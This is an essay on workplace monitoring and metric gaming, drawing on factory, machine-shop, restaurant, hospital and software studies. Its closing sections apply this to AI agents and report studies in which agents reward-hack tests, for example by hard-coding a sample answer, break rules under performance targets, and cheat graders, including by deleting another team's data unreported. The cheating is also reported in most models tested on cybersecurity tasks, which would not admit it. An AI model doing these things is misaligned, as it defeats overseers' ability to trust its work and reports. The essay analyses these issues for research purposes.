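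Operators attributed the gain in roughly equal parts to three changes. They could adjust the line when a problem arose, for example by moving to help at a bottleneck. They could try ideas before having to defend them, and the students listed 16 such experiments in the first week. They also lost less time to visitors who chatted or picked up parts, and to pretending to follow the official method. So hidden improvements explain much of the gain, but some of it came from fewer interruptions and would have occurred even if the operators had nothing to hide.

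Only two lines had curtains, and Bernstein couldn't take them down again to see whether output fell, because the busy season began and the factory then changed its products. The workers also knew the job well and took pride in outproducing other lines. Curtains around workers without that pride might just hide idleness. The factory also kept measuring output and defects, so the experiment is an argument against watching how people work, but it doesn't show that employers should stop measuring what they produce.

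### How workarounds spoil the next target

Managers use this month's record to set next month's target, so a workaround can mislead them long after the shift ends. One of the students counted 17 people on a section of line that officially had 13 stations, with one operator each. When managers came round, the extra workers waited in a rest area. Anyone who divided the section's output by 13 would have overestimated output per person by about 31%. If the factory set a target from that figure, the line would need to hide extra workers again to meet it.

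Operators also said that when the target went up, engineers and line leaders helped until the line reached it, then left. The trial would have shown only that the line could reach the new target with more people than it was supposed to have.

Workers can also keep a target too easy by holding back output. The sociologist Donald Roy spent eleven months in 1944 and 1945 as a drill operator in an American machine shop, which he described in "Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop" (1952). The shop paid him by the piece, with a guaranteed minimum of 85 cents an hour. His colleagues warned him never to hand in more than about $1.29 worth of work an hour or, they said, the firm would retime the job and cut the price it paid per piece.

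Roy's record shows how well the warning worked. He earned at least the guaranteed rate in 669 of his piecework hours. He made between $1.25 and $1.34 an hour in three-quarters of those hours, and more than that for only an hour and a half. Yet he could earn more than $2 an hour on several jobs when he tested himself. On jobs where he reached the limit, he was idle for about two hours of each eight-hour day in his last two months. Operators who got ahead kept some finished parts back to hand in the next day, so the daily figures looked steady.

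The workers went even more slowly on jobs that did not yet have a price, because the firm would use their times to set one. Roy once followed advice to do the same and made 64 gears in a day. The next day the job had a price, and he made 150 in seven and a half hours. The first day's data would have made the job look more than twice as hard as it was.

Roy admits that the talk of price cuts doesn't prove that fear of them caused the slow work. Testing that would require removing the fear and seeing whether output rose. He also observed only one shop and relied heavily on his own output. Pendleton, Lupton and colleagues (2019), in *Back to the Shop Floor*, note that Michael Burawoy found workers playing similar games with the pay system in the same shop some thirty years later. They also note that Roy saw men treat the target as a game and slow down even when they could safely have earned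 more. Money therefore probably explains much of the behaviour, but not all.

Economists call the financial part the ratchet effect, because good performance raises the next target and poor performance may not lower it again. Martin Weitzman worked out how strong it is in "The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives" (1980). Suppose a picker earns £1 for every item above her target, and each week the target moves a tenth of the way toward her actual output. One extra item earns her £1 now, but it raises next week's target by 0.1 items, the following week's by 0.09, and so on. If she has a 2% chance of leaving each week, these higher targets will cost her about 83p on average, so the extra item is worth about 17p to her.

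More generally, a bonus of α has an effective value of

α × r ÷ (r + λ)

where λ is the share of the gap that the target closes each week and r is the rate at which the worker discounts the future, including the chance that she leaves. An employer who updates targets quickly gets fresher data, but gives workers more reason to spoil it. Workers who expect to stay for years have the strongest reason, so the most experienced people may hold back the most.

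The ratchet effect is probably weaker at Amazon, which judges pickers against their co-workers. One picker's speed hardly affects the standard she has to meet, but if everyone sped up, they would all work harder and the slowest 5% could still face discipline. Pickers would therefore benefit from holding back as a group, but each has little reason to do it alone. Keeping the pace down would take the kind of pressure that Roy's colleagues put on him, which would be hard to organise in a big warehouse with high staff turnover.

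### Would better detection solve the problem?

Employers and regulators often respond to workarounds by trying to detect them better. This makes most sense for false records, because the correct information is recorded elsewhere. The phone factory's computer already had the real hourly count. Troopers in Tennessee photograph a driver's log as soon as they stop him, so that nobody can change it unnoticed during the inspection. Investigators can also compare a log with fuel and toll receipts. Better checks would catch some cheats and deter others.

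But an accurate log doesn't remove the reason for cheating, and some drivers seem to have responded to the original mandate by speeding. In the factory, if the whiteboards had been accurate, managers would have come over to complain about every slow hour, even though the line met its daily target.

Detection is much less useful against people who hold back, because the record of what they did is accurate but doesn't show the employer how much they could have done. In August 1945, Roy's colleague Al McCann and the man on the other shift were making hinge parts slowly, hoping for a better price. A foreman sat behind McCann for at least an hour, but McCann kept working slowly without looking up. Two days later he told Roy that the price had gone up from 23 cents a part to 31, and that each part took 16 minutes. A few weeks later, having given up hope of another increase, he was making them in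 about 11.

Closer monitoring can slow work when it stops workers from using faster methods that the rules forbid. The phone factory's open floor let workers see managers coming, so they could use their own methods the rest of the time. Constant video would have removed that warning, and unless managers also changed the rules, workers would have had to use the slower official methods all day.

Workers on the curtained lines moved the whiteboards outside the curtain and kept writing smooth hourly figures on them for anyone walking past. Inside, they put the computer's real count on several monitors, then asked the engineers to install a large screen showing the shift's target and their progress toward it. They wanted to know when they were falling behind, and the curtain let them do something about it before anyone came to complain.

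## When monitoring improves the work

Workers can find a record of their own work useful, as the operators behind the curtain did when they asked for a screen that counted their output. Researchers have also reported cases where monitoring seems to have reduced theft, improved service or made care safer. Knowing the average effect of monitoring helps in judging whether these cases are typical.

### The average effect

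Two teams of psychologists have estimated this by meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 233 results from 70 separate samples. The 2020 preprint by Ravid and colleagues covers 73 samples totaling 17,512 people. Both teams report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where zero means no link between monitoring and the outcome. The table gives each estimate with its 95% confidence interval.

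| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues (preprint) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) |
| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or theft | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | no separate estimate |

Siegel and colleagues' estimate for performance is close to zero, and its interval allows for only a tiny average gain. The preprint of *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) was slightly more favourable, reporting a small gain on people's core tasks (0.11, from 0.03 to 0.19). The published version expanded the analysis to 94 samples and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

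Both teams found more stress among monitored people. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker was more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring and stress were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.19, the figure would be about 61%. These differences are small, but workers may experience them for years.

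It is less clear how much of the stress comes from the monitoring itself. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress in real workplaces and none in laboratories. Laboratory volunteers may worry less because they have no job to lose. But employers also find simple, repetitive jobs the easiest to monitor, and those jobs can be stressful even without monitoring. The link between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour is similarly uncertain, because almost all the evidence comes from surveys and employers may monitor more where staff already misbehave.

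There is little newer pooled evidence. *Does Digitalization Benefit Employees?* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers digital technology at work in general, so its averages can't isolate the effect of monitoring.

### What the averages can't detect

A meta-analysis depends on the measures that the original researchers used. If a researcher installs software that counts keystrokes and then judges people's work by that count, people who type faster but make more mistakes will appear to have improved. In the earlier worked example, a worker who gave the unmeasured part of her job half its proper weight raised her recorded score by 26% while the true value of her work fell by 5%. Averaging a hundred such studies would give a more precise estimate of the 26% rise but would not detect the 5% fall.

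Siegel and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance, both in the 25 samples that measured quantity and in the 15 that measured quality. This is some evidence against a general fall in quality, but the interval for quality runs from −0.12 to 0.10, so a modest loss is possible. Only four of the 15 quality samples came from real workplaces. The multitask model predicts a loss only in quality that the monitoring system doesn't record, and Siegel and colleagues didn't analyze that kind of quality separately.

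The preprint has no separate estimate for quality. The closest estimate is for contextual performance, meaning contributions outside a person's core tasks, such as helping colleagues. Across nine samples, the correlation between monitoring and contextual performance was also −0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.11.

An average near zero can also combine real gains with real losses. Stanton and Julian's volunteers neglected quantity when they knew the computer was monitoring quality, and neglected quality when they knew it was monitoring quantity. Monitoring affected all four results, but pooling them might suggest that it had no effect. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and performance varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.10, so it could plausibly be −0.2 in one workplace and 0.2 in another.

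Many of the pooled studies were also done in conditions unlike those in the workplaces where monitoring is most intensive. Half date from 2009 or earlier, and most took place in call centres or laboratories. In one study, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Siegel and colleagues excluded studies of hand-washing in hospitals because washing hands is a single, well-defined behaviour, whereas a job has many parts. This is reasonable for estimating the effect on whole jobs, but it removes cases where, under the multitask model, monitoring should work unusually well because the system can record most of what the employer wants.

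An employer may be choosing between monitoring software and a manager who watches people in person, rather than between software and no monitoring. In a laboratory experiment, 115 people did a computerised task with a human supervisor, with computer monitoring or with nobody watching. Those with a human supervisor did lower-quality work than the other two groups, while the amount of work did not differ significantly. So software might improve quality where it replaces a human supervisor, even if it adds nothing for people who previously worked alone.

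### Purpose, intrusiveness and openness

The way employers monitor might explain some of this variation. The preprint compares monitoring by its stated purpose. Where the employer gave an administrative or safety reason, monitoring correlated with better performance on core tasks (0.20, from 0.03 to 0.36). The correlation was 0.08 where the purpose was appraisal, profit or loss prevention, and −0.05 (from −0.17 to 0.07) where the employer gave no reason. This order is plausible, since workers who know why they are being monitored have a better idea of what to improve. But the intervals overlap, and each estimate rests on 8 to 11 samples that differed in other ways.

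Ravid and colleagues also pooled studies that compared one form of monitoring with another. Performance was worse under more invasive monitoring, which covered more of what people did, singled out individuals or gave them less control (−0.22, from −0.42 to −0.01). This estimate comes from only six samples, and its interval barely excludes zero. Attitudes to work were better when monitoring was more transparent, so that people knew more about how and why they were watched (0.24, from 0.10 to 0.39). The link between transparency and performance was weaker and could be zero (0.10, from −0.06 to 0.25). An employer that explains its monitoring can therefore expect less resentment, but nobody has shown that doing so improves performance.

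### Theft in restaurants

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), one of the largest field studies of monitoring, examined theft by waiters at 392 American restaurants in five chains. The restaurants installed software called Restaurant Guard, which searched the till records for known tricks. In the most common one, a customer pays cash for a cola, and the waiter moves the cola to the bill of someone who has just ordered the same thing. The restaurant sells two colas but records one, and the waiter keeps the first customer's cash.

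The software sent managers a weekly report naming the waiters involved. It reported only flagrant cases, which averaged $108 a week per restaurant. The vendor also ran it on records from before the installation, so the researchers could count earlier thefts that managers had not known about. The installation dates depended mainly on the vendor team's schedule, so restaurants were less likely to get the software just when their sales were about to change.

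After installation, detected theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week. Recorded revenue rose by 7%, or $2,975 a week, and drink sales rose by 10.5%. Average tips, which had been 14.8% of the bill, rose by 0.3 percentage points.

Most of the change came from existing employees. Managers were reluctant to dismiss thieves because they would have had to replace a large share of their staff. Many just let staff know the software existed. Pierce and colleagues explain the result with the multitask model. Waiters could make extra money from theft or tips, so when theft became riskier, they put more effort into selling and service.

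The tips are the best evidence that service improved. The researchers calculated them from card payments, so waiters who pocket cash don't affect the figure. But the gain is small, about 15 cents on a $50 bill.

The rise in revenue is harder to interpret. It is more than a hundred times the fall in detected theft, and some of it may come from a drop in theft that the software never detected. When a waiter stops hiding sales, recorded revenue goes up even if he sells nothing extra. Longer hours may explain more of the rise. Sales per waiter rose by between $1.05 and $2.69 an hour, depending on the method. An average restaurant had about 15 or 16 waiters, and staff averaged 22 hours a week, so this comes to between $360 and $920 a week per restaurant, at most about a third of the total rise. Waiters with no record of theft worked over 10% more hours after the installation. Managers may have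 rewarded them with extra shifts, or the restaurants may just have been busier.

The software vendor began sending managers weekly rankings of waiters at the same time, and these rankings alone could have raised sales. But bartenders, who weren't ranked, improved by similar amounts, so the rankings probably weren't the main cause. The researchers couldn't tell whether staff began stealing food and drink from the stockroom instead of cash.

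Like the truck drivers who got logging devices, these waiters lost a way of making money that broke the rules, and looked for another. Drivers who could no longer exceed their hours could make up the time by speeding, while waiters who could no longer pocket cash could make up the money by being attentive, which customers were already paying for. Before installing a monitor, an employer could ask how workers will make up the income they lose.

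### Hand-washing in hospitals

Hospital staff often don't clean their hands when they should. They mean to, but a nurse may need to do so up to 100 times in a 12-hour shift, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*. In an earlier study by the same researchers, caregivers cleaned their hands on 43% of occasions at the start of such a shift and 35% at the end.

Staats, Dai and colleagues, in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, tested whether tracking would get hospital staff to sanitise their hands more often. More than 5,200 caregivers in 71 hospital units wore radio badges that registered when they used a sanitiser dispenser. Average use rose from 28.4 to 46 times per bed per day when the tracking began. Staff without badges did not change their habits, which suggests that the tracking caused the rise. Units that already had better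 compliance gained more.

Use rose until the twentieth month, then declined. After three years it had returned to its level in the first month of tracking, which was still well above the level before tracking began. Staats and colleagues warn managers that they can't just "monitor and forget".

Some units later stopped tracking individuals but kept counting how often people used the dispensers. In those units, use fell to 28.4 times per bed per day, compared with 35 before the study. The researchers suggest that three years of tracking had crowded out the caregivers' own motivation, much as Frey would predict, so little remained when the tracking ended. Staff may instead have taken the end of tracking as a sign that management no longer thought hand-washing important. Or managers may have dropped the tracking because they had lost interest in hygiene, which could also explain the fall in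 use.

Whichever explanation is right, an employer who tries monitoring and then stops may leave the work worse than it was before. At the bakery chain, work improved when the checklists were removed, but the chain had dropped a form about smiling and told staff that it trusted them. A hospital that drops tracking might do better if it also explains why and finds another way to show that hygiene matters.

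Dispenser use is a good but imperfect measure of hand hygiene. A nurse can trigger a dispenser on the way past without cleaning her hands properly, and patients benefit only if infections fall. If each cleaning takes 20 seconds, 100 a shift would take over half an hour, and these figures don't show what the nurses did less of to make that time.

### Doubling output at a software firm

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests each developer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and found that average monthly pull requests per active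 developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

The target itself seems to have had little effect. Output rose by only about 10% after the announcement, once the researchers accounted for each developer's use of AI. Most of the remaining increase came as individual developers used AI more, or in early 2026, when output rose across the whole company. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether a target makes people more productive, but a more useful test of whether a target metric can double without an obvious loss of quality.

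The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, did not rise. One would expect it to rise if developers had been merging a lot of broken code. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly.

However, developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and a revert rate doesn't count these repairs. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. Code that works can also be hard for the next person to change, and a revert rate doesn't measure that either.

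Growth also makes the revert rate look better than it is. The number of pull requests at the company roughly tripled in a year. If a fault takes six months to find, the revert is counted against a month's output about 1.8 times as large as in the month of the faulty change. The revert rate would then look more than 40% lower than the true share of bad changes. Counting each revert against the month of the original change would avoid this, but the results would take longer to arrive.

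Finally, somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it, and people were looking less closely. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of pull requests tripled, people commented on more of them than before, but the number without a human comment roughly quadrupled. This may not matter if AI reviewers catch what people used to catch, but if they don't, faults could build up for some time without affecting the revert rate.

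Human review has also declined at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the code repositories of 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. Compared with all pull requests in early 2024, human reviewers by June 2026 were making 36% as many comments per thousand lines on pull requests that used AI, and 46% as many on those with no trace of AI. Some of the fall may be harmless, for example if AI writes longer code that needs fewer comments per line.

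### Conditions that favour improvement

Monitoring is most likely to help when the metric closely matches the goal. Using a dispenser is most of what a hospital means by hand hygiene, and reports of stolen cash measure honesty at the till almost directly. The number of merged pull requests is a less direct measure of what a software company wants, and average handle time is an even less direct measure of whether a customer's problem was solved. Even a close match isn't enough if meeting the metric pushes people toward worse behavior, as logging devices seem to have done with some truck drivers.

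Using the record for coaching also seems to help. Commercial drivers took fewer risks when a supervisor went through the videos with them, but not when a light in the cab only warned them. In *The Invisible Eye?*, agents who got their call scores more often did slightly better. The meta-analyses contain little evidence on this point. Siegel and colleagues found only two samples that tested how monitoring for development affected performance, and the average correlation was zero, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.17.

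They also found that monitoring was much more strongly associated with stress when the system gave people feedback (0.27) than when it didn't (−0.02). The difference may mostly reflect the setting, because three of the four samples with feedback came from real workplaces and all 11 without it came from laboratories. The finding also may not apply to coaching, since a running count on a screen is very different from a conversation with somebody who wants to help.

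The evidence for giving workers a say in monitoring is strong for attitudes, but there is almost none for performance. In the preprint, people with more control over how and when their employer monitored them had better attitudes to work (0.24, interval 0.12 to 0.36) and were more likely to think the monitoring fair. Only three samples covered performance, and the interval, −0.55 to 0.69, is too wide to show whether control helps or harms it.

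It is still reasonable to expect some benefit, because workers usually know from daily experience what a metric leaves out. A packer can explain why large orders worsen her takt time, and a call-centre agent knows which customers will ring back. Staff at the German bakeries could tell which forms were useful.

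## Which of these effects carry over to AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task step by step, for example by reading files, running programs and sending messages. Developers train many agents to raise a score, so the multitask model is the obvious one to check first. The other mechanisms need checking one at a time, because agents, unlike human workers, can't suffer physical strain or lose wages.

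### How agents learn from a score

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times, and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward signal. The grader may be a set of automated tests, a person or another model. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's parameters to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

Reward hacking means getting a higher reward without doing what the designers wanted. Suppose a test checks that a program for adding up invoices returns £312 for a sample file. An agent could write code that adds up the invoices, or code that recognises the sample file and returns £312. Both pass the test, so training reinforces both equally.

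Long tasks make this harder to prevent. An agent might take 300 actions to build a program and then get a single pass or fail. The simplest training methods credit the whole attempt, so a pass also reinforces any careless steps along the way. A longer task also gives the agent more chances to do things that the grader doesn't check, such as deleting a file that someone else needs. Some faults appear only when another programmer tries to change the code months later, after training has finished.

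### Dispositions and reasons

Training changes an agent's dispositions, so its effects can last longer than those of a manager changing a worker's incentives. If Amazon stopped tracking how fast its warehouse pickers work, a picker who had been skipping careful lifting could go back to it the same day. An agent that learned to skip documentation because it didn't count toward its score may keep skipping it after the scoring stops, even for a customer who wants it. The closest parallel in employment is staff turnover, since a warehouse that keeps dismissing its slowest workers ends up with different people even if nobody's character changes.

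The agent may learn a narrow habit, such as leaving out documentation, or a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. An agent with the general strategy is more like an employee, because its behaviour depends on who seems to be checking.

Agents also respond to what people tell them about how their work will be judged. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade the kind of code that could pass the test, but an honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault. Under the basic instructions, 4 of 68 agents cheated. When the instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 did. The agents weren't trained in between, so the added sentence had an effect much like a manager announcing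 a target.

### Wang and Huang's model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. They make five assumptions:

1. The quality of the work has more than one dimension.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has limited resources to divide between dimensions.
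5. Each tool the agent can use adds a dimension of quality, and some pairs of tools add another.

The agent behaves as if it gave each dimension an effective weight. If a dimension has a true value of w to the principal and the evaluation rewards it at a rate of r, the effective weight is

λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers the dimension, and (1 − λ)w if it doesn't.

Here λ is the "alignment gap", a number between 0 and 1 for how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang's "distortion index" is the effective weight divided by w. The index is above 1 where the evaluation gives something too much weight, and the agent then puts too much effort into it. For example, if human raters prefer a pleasing wrong answer to an uncomfortable right one, the model learns to flatter. The index can also fall below 1 for a dimension that the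 evaluation covers but gives too little weight. Every dimension that the evaluation leaves out has an index of 1 − λ, the lowest possible value.

From the first four assumptions, Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort than it ideally should into the dimensions that the evaluation misses, and that the total value of the work suffers. (In some special cases, a missed dimension can keep its ideal share.)

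In the earlier example, the value of the work is √a + √b. If the evaluation rewards the measured part at its true weight of 1, the model's effective weights are 1 and 1 − λ, so a λ of 0.5 lowers the value by 5%, as before. If the evaluation instead rewards the measured part at a rate of 2, with the same λ, the effective weights become 1.5 and 0.5, the measured part gets 90% of the effort, and the loss grows to 11%.

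Wang and Huang say developers can calculate the distortion index before releasing an agent, because they can analyse a reward model mathematically, which no employer can do with a supervisor's judgement. This should help when a reward model gives the wrong weight to a known dimension, such as the length of an answer. It helps less with omitted dimensions, because developers have to list a dimension before they can calculate anything for it.

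Estimating λ is also difficult. Wang and Huang suggest comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. But an agent that has learned a fixed habit of skipping documentation will skip it either way, so the comparison would put λ near zero no matter how distorted the agent's priorities were.

The fifth assumption leads to their most striking claim. With T tools, they assume that there are at least

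T + α × T(T − 1)/2

dimensions of quality, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact. Suppose one pair in five interacts and developers can afford two checks per tool. With 10 tools there are 19 dimensions, and 20 checks can cover them all. With 100 tools there are 1,090 dimensions, and 200 checks cover 18% of them. With 1,000 tools, coverage is 2%. Wang and Huang prove that coverage approaches zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of that number. They conclude that reward hacking gets steadily worse as agents gain tools.

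### Does less coverage mean more harm?

This conclusion doesn't follow from falling coverage alone. Wang and Huang cite their first result in support, but it shows only that some distortion exists, not that distortion increases as coverage falls. To see what else is needed, suppose a job has many equally valuable parts, each with the same square-root returns as in the example, and λ is 0.5.

| Share of parts the evaluation covers | Value lost if each covered part keeps the same reward | Value lost if the same total reward falls on fewer parts |
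|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 4% | 29% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 71% |

In the middle column, the agent always gives a covered part four times as much effort as an uncovered one. When only 1% of the parts are covered, they take little of the total effort, so little is lost. In the right-hand column, the whole reward is concentrated on that 1%, and each covered part gets about 2,600 times the effort of an uncovered one.

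Many AI agents are probably closer to the right-hand column, because an agent that gets one point for passing its tests gets that point however little they cover. So Wang and Huang's warning may well be right, but that depends on how developers scale the reward as well as on how much they check. Wang and Huang also treat all dimensions as if they mattered, although most of the 100,900 dimensions of an agent with 1,000 tools might concern combinations that it hardly ever uses.

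### Are the dimensions separate?

In Wang and Huang's model, effort on one dimension improves only that dimension. This is often false for software. An agent that works to understand a program is more likely to pass the tests and to write code that others can maintain. Wang and Huang accept that unmeasured dimensions can benefit in this way, but argue that some neglect will remain as long as they overlap only partly with the measured ones.

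The amount of neglect could change a great deal, though. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) uses a principal-agent model in which the dimensions of an agent's output constrain one another. In the √a + √b example, a constraint of this kind could be that the agent can't put more than twice as much effort into the measured part as into the other. Even an agent that cares only about its score then has to give a third of its effort to the unmeasured part, and the value falls by 1.4% instead of 29%.

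Links between dimensions can also do harm. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan give the example of a model that can't avoid making things up without getting worse in other respects. Rewarding it for doing well in those respects would then also lead it to make things up more.

The assumption of limited effort holds for agents, since every step uses computing time, but a developer can double an agent's computing time far more easily than an employer can double a picker's hours. In the √a + √b example, 11% more effort makes up for the loss when λ is 0.5. More computing time wouldn't help with a job like the builder's, which is worthless if one part gets no effort.

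### Can evaluation keep up?

Wang and Huang think evaluation will fall behind because connecting each new tool takes the same amount of work, while checking how it interacts with existing tools takes more work as the number of tools grows. One objection is that a single grader could judge the finished job as a whole instead of checking each interaction separately.

They reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so almost all of the quality remains uncontrolled. This confuses how many scores a grader produces with how many things affect the score. In their own model, the principal's objective is also a single number. If a grader reported exactly √a + √b, an agent maximising that single score would split its effort evenly, which is ideal.

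The main difficulty is that no grader knows the true value of a long piece of work. An AI grader that reads the whole record of an agent's actions may judge many interactions at once, more cheaply than Wang and Huang assume, but it may still miss whatever its training didn't teach it to recognise. Wang and Huang predict that the same AI model will do worse on unevaluated dimensions when it has more tools. Researchers can test this by varying the number of tools and measuring aspects of quality that the grader doesn't score.

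### Passing tests and doing the job

If training on scores shifts effort toward what is scored, agents should do better on benchmarks than on ordinary work, where more of the quality goes unmeasured. The research group Epoch AI tested this on its own work. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Those two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the real work, 17 points less than Fable 5.2.

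An earlier round used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models met 65% of the criteria on average, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that anyone who submitted such work would have had it rejected or sent back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean one.

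Hong, Burnham and Bye give three reasons why benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is. Designers often calibrate them against earlier models instead of people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Only the last resembles a worker shifting effort toward a metric. A model may also make a poor chart because design is hard to learn.

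The multitask model compares an agent's division of effort with the ideal one, so it doesn't predict that unmeasured quality will fall over time. Between the two rounds, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82%. If the rounds are comparable, work that is hard to grade is improving too. A better check would be to compare one model at different stages of training. If its documentation got worse while its test results improved, displacement would be a likely cause.

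Studies of code get closer to showing neglect. In "Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation" (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed automated tests on 38% of the tasks, but human review found none of it ready to merge. Common faults included missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy formatting. A model that can fix a bug can usually write a paragraph explaining the fix, so inability is a less convincing explanation here than it is for the chart. But 18 tasks are too few to establish how common the problem was in this early-2025 model, let alone in current ones.

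### Agents under performance targets

Researchers have also given agents, without further training, targets like those managers give workers. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tied multi-step tasks to a performance indicator that an agent could improve by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. In some versions the instructions directly demanded the result, and in others they only put the agent under pressure to do well. Across 12 models, violation rates ranged from 0% to 62.8%, and most models broke rules at least a quarter of the time.

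Some models resist pressure to meet a target and others don't, like the call-centre staff that Nagin and colleagues studied. The rates of misconduct don't show how much of it the target caused, since a model might break some of the same rules by mistake. Measuring that requires comparing behaviour under stronger and weaker pressure.

*EAIR* (2026), a study of companies that run several AI agents together, compared agents under mild and strong pressure to meet performance targets. The agents handled customers' complaints. Each could approve up to $20 in compensation on its own, but total payments had to stay under $40 for the quarter. The researchers simulated 30 quarters at each level of pressure, and the strong pressure included warnings from a manager.

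| | Mild pressure | Strong pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters in which several agents' permitted payments together broke the cap | 21 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Average compensation paid | $62.83 | $71.96 |
| Success in meeting the service target | 7.3% | 7.3% |

The agents spent more under strong pressure and served customers no better. They also broke the shared spending limit more often, but 30 quarters at each level are too few to rule out chance as the reason. There is stronger evidence that the agents usually broke the limit even under mild pressure. In nearly all violations, each payment was within the individual agent's limit and only the total was too high. The agents had access to the shared limit but often failed to apply it to the next payment. A manager who saw only the violations might suspect gaming, but much of the problem was poor coordination.

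The wording of a target can also make misconduct hard to identify. *CoffeeBench* (2026) has agents run competing coffee businesses. When their only instruction was to maximise net income, no agent traded with its rival or even sent it a message. In a separate test of integrity, the researchers told agents that they would be replaced if they missed a $20,000 revenue target, and that profit was irrelevant to their evaluation. These instructions add a threat, but they also change the job, so an agent that sells coffee at a loss is doing what it was told. Only dishonest ways of raising revenue would be clear misconduct.

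### Gaming the grader

An agent that cheats its grader is the clearest counterpart to false records. Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%.

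Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a test. In an example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. A packer does something similar when she hits her rate by leaving a mess for the next person.

These rates are too far apart for frequent cheating to be an unavoidable result of training on scores. Wang and Huang's proof doesn't imply otherwise, because it concerns how an agent divides its effort, and an agent can neglect quality without cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated about a fifth as often as Fable 5.2 in Gray Swan's tests but did considerably worse on Epoch's real work, so a company that chose an agent by its cheating rate alone could still get poor work.

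Results also depend heavily on the test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Cybersecurity tasks involve breaking into systems, so agents may violate rules more readily in them than when they tidy up storage.

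Human inspectors and AI judges both make mistakes when detecting cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by building shortcuts into coding tasks so that a program can tell when an agent takes one. The secret inspectors in the Fujian factories did a similar job, but they could find any defect, while the planted shortcuts reveal only the cheating that the designers thought of.

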